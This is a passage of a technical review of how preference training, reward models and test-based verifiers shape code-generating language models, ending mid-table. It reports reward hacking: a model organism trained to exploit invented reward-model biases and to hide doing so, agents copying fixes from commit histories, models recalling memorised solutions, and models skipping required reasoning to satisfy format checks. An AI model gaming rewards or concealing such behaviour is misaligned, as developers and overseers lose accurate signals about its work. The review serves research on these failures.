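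Chandna, Fluri and Carroll didn't repeat the human study for either task, and they didn't rerun the programming training or the story training with the task-specific reward model. A single run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time. For programming, they inspected the code and data instead. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and lost their endings, and the model's programs also had to fit within 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to read.

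These limits probably don't explain the whole programming result. The comparison run rewarded for passing every test presumably had the same limits, yet led to much less approval of wrong programs. The limits may still have made the effect larger, and only a new run without them would show by how much.

The evaluators were also weak at this task from the start. They were right 69% of the time before the model was trained and 54% afterward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that about 35% of the starting model's programs were correct. If that rate held in the human study, rejecting every program would have been right 65% of the time.

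The programming half of the study still gives reasonable evidence that optimizing against a few easy tests produces programs that people wrongly accept when they also rely on a few easy tests. It doesn't show that optimizing against a reward model trained on code preferences would have the same effect. The story half mainly illustrates what happens when the reward is computed without the facts needed to judge an answer. A reward model that scores a change to a program without the rest of the codebase may have the same problem, because the change can look fine and still break something elsewhere.

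### Feedback from annotators and from users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in production systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, whereas the standard method, as used for InstructGPT, relies on paid annotators.

The difference matters for correctness because a developer has much more control over annotators and can give them instructions, test results, more time and a second opinion. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button or accepts a suggestion is reacting in the middle of other work. The quick votes in Copilot Arena are closer to these reactions than to an annotator's verdict.

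One advantage of user signals may be that they can arrive later, like the persistence measure that Chi and colleagues want to add to Copilot Arena. A developer who deletes an accepted function because it crashed gives information about correctness that an annotator with ten minutes doesn't have. How well a user signal tracks correctness could therefore depend heavily on whether the model's developer records the acceptance or the deletion.

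### Training on pairs labelled by tests and tools

Experiments in which programs did the labelling let us see what preference training does when the labels are sound. Yin and colleagues built a separate set of preference pairs for each of several qualities. For correctness, they paired the solutions to a problem that scored best and worst on its tests. For security, they inserted vulnerabilities into working solutions and paired the two versions. For efficiency, they paired the most and least efficient solutions.

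They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the better solution in each pair, DPO used both, and a third version applied DPO after fine-tuning. They then had each model write five solutions to each of 500 new problems. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
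| Problems with a correct solution | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Secure outputs, on a separate benchmark | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Problems with a correct and efficient solution | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Efficient share of the correct solutions | 69.9% | 83.6% | 77.3% | 86.2% |

A solution counts as efficient here if it is more efficient than the benchmark's own. DPO alone raised correctness on five of the six models by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points and lowered it slightly on the other. Fine-tuning produced higher correctness than DPO on every model. Adding DPO after fine-tuning lowered correctness on five models and left the sixth unchanged. DPO contributed little to security, with or without fine-tuning first.

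Some of fine-tuning's advantage probably comes from the data. The solutions included programs by people and by models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, so the small models were imitating better programmers. They also learned from contrasts between programs they might rarely have written themselves.

Yin and colleagues give another reason, which has to do with what DPO's loss leaves open. The loss depends on how the odds between the two programs in a pair change, and not on how probable either one is. It can therefore fall while both become less likely. They illustrate this with three possible answers:

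| | Answer 1 (chosen) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The policy with zero fine-tuning loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If answer 3 is a wrong program, the DPO policy in the second row gives the correct answer less often than before, even though it has learned the preference perfectly. When the researchers tracked actual DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected programs both fell. No rater made a mistake here, so better labels for the same pairs wouldn't fix the problem.

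The same freedom could help when the best answer isn't in the data. DPO might shift probability towards a program faster than any in the training pairs, so Yin and colleagues recommend following fine-tuning with DPO to improve efficiency, complexity and conciseness. Their results only partly support this. After DPO, a larger share of the correct programs were efficient. But the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution rose on only four of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two of the 500 problems. On one of the other models, Magicoder, it fell from 21.0% to 18.4%.

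The trade-off is clearer for complexity. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct programs, DPO after fine-tuning raised the share that were simpler than the benchmark's from 96.2% to 97.6%. But the share of problems for which the model found a correct and simple solution fell from 22.8% to 20.4%. A developer who looked only at the working programs would see an improvement, because that comparison excludes the programs that no longer worked.

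### When the pairs come from the model itself

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, avoided the mismatch between the model and its training data by having each model generate its own pairs. For correctness, they ran the model's programs and paired one that passed with one that failed, yielding about 33,000 to 70,000 pairs per model. They first fine-tuned each model on the passing programs, then applied DPO or BoNBoN, a related method that trains on the contrast between the best and worst of several samples.

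They did this with two versions of each of five models. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the other had already been tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with extensive tests, before training and after both fine-tuning and DPO:

| Model | Base: before | Base: after | Instruction-tuned: before | Instruction-tuned: after |
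|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67.1 | 70.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 39.6 | 37.8 | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 28.0 | 29.9 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.8 | 1.2 | 31.7 | 31.7 |

The large gain is on the base version of Llama 3, and about two-thirds of it came from the fine-tuning step. Even with this gain, the model solved fewer problems than the instruction-tuned version had before any of this training. Among the instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what developers deploy, one solved three more problems after training, one solved seven fewer, and three solved the same number as before.

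Sivapiran and Uddin summarise their results more favourably, saying that training improved the instruction-tuned models in 51% of cases on functional tasks, which include correctness and efficiency. Elsewhere they report net improvements of only 15.8%, with 47.4% of cases getting worse. The two figures may be based on different definitions of improvement, so the scores are a safer guide.

Results were somewhat better for efficiency than for correctness. On a benchmark of running speed, DPO raised the scores of four of the five instruction-tuned models by 0.5 to 3.6 points and lowered Llama 3's by 1 point. The preference pairs contrasted passing programs with failing ones, so the labels were not based directly on speed. The study did not include a security benchmark.

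Separate preference pairs covered readability, style, explanation and similar qualities, and GPT-3.5 graded the results out of ten. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 improved from 5.42 to 6.53 after DPO. The same model had lost seven problems on HumanEval+, but that was with different pairs, so we can't conclude that a single model became both more polished and less correct. Testing that would mean running the style-trained model on the correctness benchmarks.

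Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that these qualities respond to training more reliably than correctness does, and advise developers to start with them. Their scores for the instruction-tuned models give little support to this. After DPO, CodeLlama's score fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and three of the other four models' scores moved by no more than 0.03 points. The paper's most striking gain, 75% for CodeLlama's base version, is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 out of ten. The scores also reflect the preferences of the judge, GPT-3.5. Sivapiran and Uddin chose it because it agreed with human annotation better than two other models did, but its agreement within one point was modest, with a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

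The two studies suggest that learning from comparisons doesn't inherently damage correctness, since accurate labels often improved it. But much of the benefit came from imitation, and the comparisons added less to models that had already learned from good examples. Neither study used human raters, so the results are probably better than a developer would get from labels that miss bugs.

### A model trained on invented reward biases

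In all these experiments, a model could learn about its reward only from the scores or labels it received. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead told a model about biases in reward models and trained it to exploit them. They were recreating Anthropic's "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it.

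They trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that attribute 52 invented biases to reward models. One is that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. At least one concerns coding style, and favours Python variables written in camelCase (`secondLargest`) over the usual snake_case (`second_largest`). Other biases penalise semicolons, functions and nullable types, and appear to concern code as well. None of these would directly favour a wrong program, although a model that avoided functions would write code that is harder to maintain.

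The researchers then trained the model with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled six responses, four of them with instructions to maximize the reward model's score. The reward was the number of invented biases each response exploited, as counted by a language model. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring ones. They held out five biases by removing every example in which the classifier found that one of them applied. A final round of training taught the model to hide what it was doing.

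After DPO, the model more often exploited both the biases it had practised and the five it had only read about. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone also made it exploit the practised biases more often, but it exploited the other five less often than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples in which the response could have exploited one of those five biases but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model not to exploit that bias, whereas DPO learns only from the difference between the two responses in each pair.

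For code, rewarding one stylistic quirk could therefore encourage others that the model associates with high scores, even if no training example contains them. But the researchers created that association by describing all the biases in the documents and asking for high-scoring responses in most of the samples. When they described a new bias only in the prompt, as a finding about reward models in a news article, the model followed it barely more often than when the article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. An ordinary policy is not given a list of biases, so it would have to discover by trial and error which features of its programs raise the score.

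## Can the biases be removed from the reward model?

A developer who knows that a reward model scores long or flattering answers too highly can try to correct the scores before training a policy on them. Current methods remove much of the bias related to length and hedging, with a small loss of accuracy. They remove much less of the bias toward sycophancy, and a policy trained on the corrected reward can get worse in ways that the correction didn't target.

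Mathematics and factual questions are good for testing these methods because the right answers are known. If padding a correct answer makes a reward model prefer a wrong one, the padding has caused a mistake. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models this way. Three belong to the Skywork family, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two are a model from AllenAI and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

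### Testing length, hedging, position and agreement

To test for length bias, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems many times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length for each problem. They then had Llama rewrite the correct solution at more than twice the length. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

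DeBERTa chose the short correct solution 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, but the long one 83.7% of the time. The newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI's model chose the short correct solution 81.2% of the time and the long one only 56.2%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The curation seems to have overcorrected. Some of the penalty for long solutions may be deserved if the rewriting introduced errors into the explanations.

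To test how reward models treat hedging, researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. The five models mostly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The models also chose the correct answer over a direct wrong one 23 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged.

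The order of the options mattered too. When a mathematics question listed its possible answers in a sentence, the accuracy of the leading Skywork model differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model sided with the user least often, 24% of the time, and DeBERTa most often, 63% of the time. AllenAI's model, though recent, did so 58% of the time.

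### Subtracting a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues correct these biases without retraining. A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and its last layer turns $h$ into a score. The researchers average $h$ over long answers and over short answers, take the difference, and scale it to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that separates long answers from short ones. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

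$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the last layer computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the new score is $w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. The correction takes away whatever the score gained or lost along $p$, so it works on models that reward length and on models that penalise it. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution over the incorrect one, before and after the correction:

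| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The same method nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging and made the remaining preference more sensible. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the leading Skywork model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it had ranked the options correctly. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time when its ranking was right and 34% when its ranking was wrong. The method reduced position bias substantially in some models and hardly at all in others.

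Removing the length direction reduced preference accuracy only slightly. The average score on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected ones, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest drop for any one model was 2.2 points. However, the loss was tested only against a threshold of 5 points, which is about the gap separating the top five models on the leaderboard. A loss large enough to affect a developer's choice of reward model could therefore pass the test.

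The method worked poorly on sycophancy. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, removing the "agrees with the user" direction from Skywork's Qwen 8B model reduced how often it agreed with a wrong user from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model to the right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With AllenAI's model on multiple-choice mathematics, the correction increased agreement with wrong users from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced acceptance of correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%.

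One possible reason is that most of these models' hidden states have no clear direction that stands for wrongful agreement alone. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sycophancy penalty of Shapira and colleagues faces the same difficulty.

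### Keeping the bias out during training

Other methods try to stop the reward model from learning the bias. The simplest is to balance the preference data so that chosen answers aren't longer than rejected ones, but this may not be enough. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes length experiments on a dataset where the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707. A standard reward model trained on this dataset still gave scores that had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate benchmark. Even when the averages are equal, chosen answers can be longer on some kinds of prompt, and the longer answers on the benchmark may also have been better.

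Deleting biased examples can also have side effects. Li and colleagues added pairs of responses to a dataset. Both responses in a pair had the same text, but the one with bold or a list was labeled as better. Removing the biased examples reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 49%, where 50% is neutral, but it also lowered all four reported RewardBench scores by 4 to 8 points. The drop in scores is surprising if they removed only the added pairs, which made up about 2% of the data and had false labels.

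*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The ordinary preference loss applies to their sum. An extra loss term trains the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output. In comparisons judged mostly by LLMs, policies trained this way beat the starting model more often than policies trained with a plain length penalty did at the same response length. The method assumes that a linear correlation captures the bias.

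Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a causal requirement: changing an irrelevant feature of an answer, and nothing else, shouldn't change its score. Testing this directly would need pairs of answers that differ only in, say, length, and such pairs are hard to produce. The researchers therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the distribution of scores should be the same for short and long answers. They sort the answers into $M$ groups by length and minimise

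$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m,m'=1}^{M} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the second term, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in length group $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the function in a fixed class whose average differs most between them. The sum covers every pair of groups. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much preference accuracy the developer will give up to make the groups' score distributions more alike.

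Equal distributions don't guarantee that length has no effect. A reward model could overvalue length on history questions and undervalue it on mathematics, and the two errors could cancel out within each group.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. With the best version of their method, that share fell to 20%. But the user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the experiment shows that the method can suppress a stock phrase but provides little evidence about whether it reduces agreement with false beliefs.

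Li and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whether or not their relationship is linear. Their objective makes the model's preferences carry more information about the two answers and less about which one is longer. They train a small classifier to predict from the hidden states which answer is longer, while training the reward model to make the classifier fail. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

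Training Llama 3.1 8B with this reward model raised its average score over nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2. About three-quarters of that gain came from one benchmark of trivia questions, on which the starting model had scored unusually low. The share of HumanEval programming problems the model solved didn't change.

### Why length can't simply be deleted

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a step that a proof needs or the lines of a function that handle an empty list. Annotators are right to prefer such answers, and a reward model trained on their preferences will give longer answers higher scores on average. Forcing the average scores to be equal across lengths makes the model underrate answers that needed the extra length.

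Wang and colleagues also tried a version that compares length groups separately within the chosen answers and the rejected answers. Long answers can then score higher overall if annotators chose them more often. This preserves justified preferences for longer answers but can also preserve unjustified ones.

Their experiments on customer reviews show that the balance can vary. They trained policies to classify the reviews as positive or negative, using data in which all the positive reviews mentioned a particular topic. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, this version raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the version that pooled chosen and rejected answers raised accuracy to 88%.

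A lower correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length isn't always an improvement. When Fein and colleagues corrected AllenAI's model, the correlation on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44 because the model had been penalising long correct answers.

A flat penalty on length can do more damage. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a penalty of 0.001 points per token. The share of HumanEval problems it solved fell from 70% to 60%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84% to 76%. With a different starting model, programming performance changed little and mathematics accuracy improved slightly.

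### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein, who led *One Bias After Another*, later examined what happens to a policy after such a correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) argues that irrelevant features tend to be correlated with each other and with quality, so removing the reward for one changes how much the policy gains from the others.

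A simple model in their proof shows how, once we fill in some numbers. Suppose a starting model's answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each following a bell curve and measured in standard deviations from its average. Longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5) and less confident (−0.5), and confidence is unrelated to quality. The reward is the sum of the three. With a KL penalty of $\tau = 1$, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, counting 1 for itself:

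| Feature | Change with length in the reward | Change with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.0 | 0 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.5 | +1.0 |

Removing length from the reward stops the answers from getting longer, as intended. But confidence then rises twice as much and quality improves by a third less, even though the reward for quality hasn't changed.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a benchmark of fixed answers can't rule this out, even if it gives the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the correlations in the answers that the policy produces, and these may differ from the correlations in the benchmark's answers. If the benchmark's answers come from the policy's own starting model, however, developers can estimate the outcome by reweighting them. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

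To test the idea in training, they used GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B with the leading Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
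| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers' explanation, that the pressure moved from length to confidence, is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a model pushed to be brief may have left out reasoning or detail it needed. The loss of accuracy matters to a developer whatever the mechanism.

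The penalty could also have increased sycophancy. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts where they were at fault, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for model and prompt. But sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

They also re-tested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. In practice, though, reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt. When the researchers used five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, all five models' corrected scores tended to be higher for longer answers, and four models' scores depended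 more strongly on length than before the correction. The accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

They recommend testing a correction by its effect on a policy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or a short training run. Developers should use at least two starting models from different families and report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They should also report whether the correction changed the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. None of the 30 published works they surveyed included enough information to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. Even the full set of tests would miss changes in any feature that nobody thought to measure.

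### Correctness that the labels don't contain

DeBERTa succeeded with long correct solutions because of their length, not through skill at mathematics, and that success disappeared with the correction. The newer models can tell many correct solutions from wrong ones, but removing length bias didn't make them better at it. Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

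If every rater missed the bug in the documented `second_largest`, their labels contain no information about it. Removing the reward model's preference for documentation might give the two functions equal scores, or even give the undocumented one a higher score, but it would do the same if the undocumented function had the bug instead.

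## Why not reward only what can be checked?

A single test on `[5, 5, 3]` would find the bug in the documented `second_largest` even if every rater missed it. A policy can't improve a test result by making its answer longer, more confident or more agreeable. A gap in the tests is also easier to fix than a misjudgment that most raters share, because a developer who finds the gap can write the missing test. Masud and colleagues therefore recommend basing the reward on execution wherever programs can run and tests take little effort, and using other signals only in support.

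Better tests can produce a better model even if nothing else about the reward changes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests to the programming-contest problems they trained models on. The share of correct programs on new problems rose from 43.5% to 46.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 54.8% to 60.0% for the 32B version.

But a verifier can still go wrong in several ways:

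| Problem with the check | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts bad work | No test of `second_largest` contains a repeated maximum | The buggy function earns as much as the correct one |
| It rejects good work | The tests call a helper function that the request never mentioned | Correct programs without the helper become less probable |
| It gives no learning signal | Every rollout fails | The policy learns nothing from the problem |
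| It measures only part of quality | The tests ignore speed, security and readability | Slow, unsafe or unreadable programs earn full reward if they pass |

### Faulty tests in two benchmarks

Three engineers screened each of 1,699 candidate software problems for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

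In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A program that fixes the issue without a function of that name fails immediately. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three issues, but the problem's description covers only one of them, so models often make the requested fix but fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated. Choosing problems that a model often fails helps find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept incorrect work, because models usually pass those.

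OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, found faults in 249 (34.1%). The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

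The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the best model passed every sound task, it must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. It could have passed them by submitting an incomplete fix, guessing an unstated requirement, or having seen the solution before.

These are benchmarks, but developers can build training tasks from public repositories in the same way. OpenAI explains that a repository's tests were written to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. If a policy trains on such a task and one rollout happens to use the function name the tests require, GRPO reinforces that rollout and discourages correct programs that used another name. Mathematics checkers can similarly reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

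### Passing without solving the task

A verifier usually checks only the finished output, so any method that passes earns the reward. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent sometimes found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs (*Research Update*, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the test, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

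Models can also memorize solutions. OpenAI identified 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that GPT-5.2 had solved although they seemed almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it.

Copied and remembered solutions may be good code, so stricter tests wouldn't catch them. Developers can cut off internet access and delete the commit history, but they can't easily remove what a model has memorised. If the model can still copy or recall solutions during training, it will learn from the reward to look for answers rather than work them out.

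Another approach is to add penalties for known tricks. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on multiple-choice medical questions, where models were supposed to reason first and then answer. Some stated the answer without any reasoning, or reasoned outside the section set aside for it. The reward for a response $g$ was

$$R(g) = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}}(g) - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}(g) - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}(g)$$

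$R_{\text{binary}}$ rewards a correct answer in the right format. $P_{\text{answer}}$ applies when the reasoning closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and $P_{\text{structural}}$ when too many words come before the reasoning section. The table compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without the penalties:

| Model and questions | Violations without penalties | With penalties | Accuracy without penalties | With penalties |
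|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same dataset | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, other dataset | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same dataset | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, other dataset | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen, but Llama did slightly worse on questions from the other dataset. With 200 questions per test, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Bin Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same kind of phrase matching and word limit that set the penalties, so a model that learned to state its answer early in words the matcher didn't recognise would appear to have improved. For code, a penalty on programs that contain the expected outputs of known tests would have the same weakness, because there are many ways to disguise a stored answer.

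### Partial credit for programs that pass some tests

When a task is so hard that every rollout fails, rewarding only programs that pass every test gives the policy no learning signal. An obvious remedy is to reward the share of tests passed, so that a program passing eight tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one passing two.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards while keeping everything else the same. They trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Besides GRPO they used RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others. On 403 new problems, the models solved these percentages with one attempt and with 16:

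| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all tests | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all tests | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up progress early in training, but the advantage later disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with the pass rate and switching to the stricter reward a third of the way through.

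The pass-rate reward did provide more varied scores. Of the groups whose rollouts didn't all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. But a higher score often didn't mean a program was closer to being correct.

In one problem, the program must compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. A brute-force solution multiplies the whole grid into one enormous integer and divides it by each cell. It passes 84% of the tests and then runs out of time. Another program follows an efficient approach but contains a logical error, so it passes fewer tests, though a small correction would fix it.

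Suppose a group contains one brute-force program that passes 84% of the tests and three efficient but faulty programs that each pass 20%. GRPO gives the brute-force program an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then makes the brute-force program more probable, even though its approach can't lead to a full pass, and makes the efficient programs less probable, even though they are close to correct. If only passing every test were rewarded, all four programs would receive the same reward and the group would have no effect on training.

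To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every rollout had failed, and for each one obtained a correct solution $y_{\text{full}}$ from a stronger model. They made one small training update, from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'$, using only the failed rollouts and their pass rates. They then measured whether the correct solution had become more probable:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

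The change was close to zero for most problems. When they added a reworded version of the correct solution to the group, the same kind of update made $y_{\text{full}}$ clearly more probable with either reward. In 20 of the groups, which they tested one rollout at a time, some failed rollouts made the correct solution more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely cancelled.

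A language model then compared the failed programs with the correct solution and sorted them into near misses and dead ends. On 318 problems the failed programs included both kinds, and on 116 of these the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), training would have reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss.

The 57.4% figure probably overstates the conflict. A problem counts if its 16 programs include just one of each kind, and the sorting treated any different core algorithm as a dead end, even though such an algorithm can also lead to a correct program. The near-zero updates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the sorting. A developer whose policy keeps failing may do better with easier problems or more rollouts than with partial credit.

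### Correctness against speed

Correctness tests don't measure speed, and training on them doesn't reliably produce fast programs. Chambon and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. Running time is objective, so it seems easy to add to the reward.

Program speed was already difficult to measure reliably. The contest problems' original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small delays elsewhere on the machine could change which program looked faster. When Chambon and colleagues timed the same code on machines also running the training, its ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They had to generate longer tests and run the programs on separate, isolated machines.

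They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with different rewards. In this table, a program counts as fast if it ranks in the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions to the same problem:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
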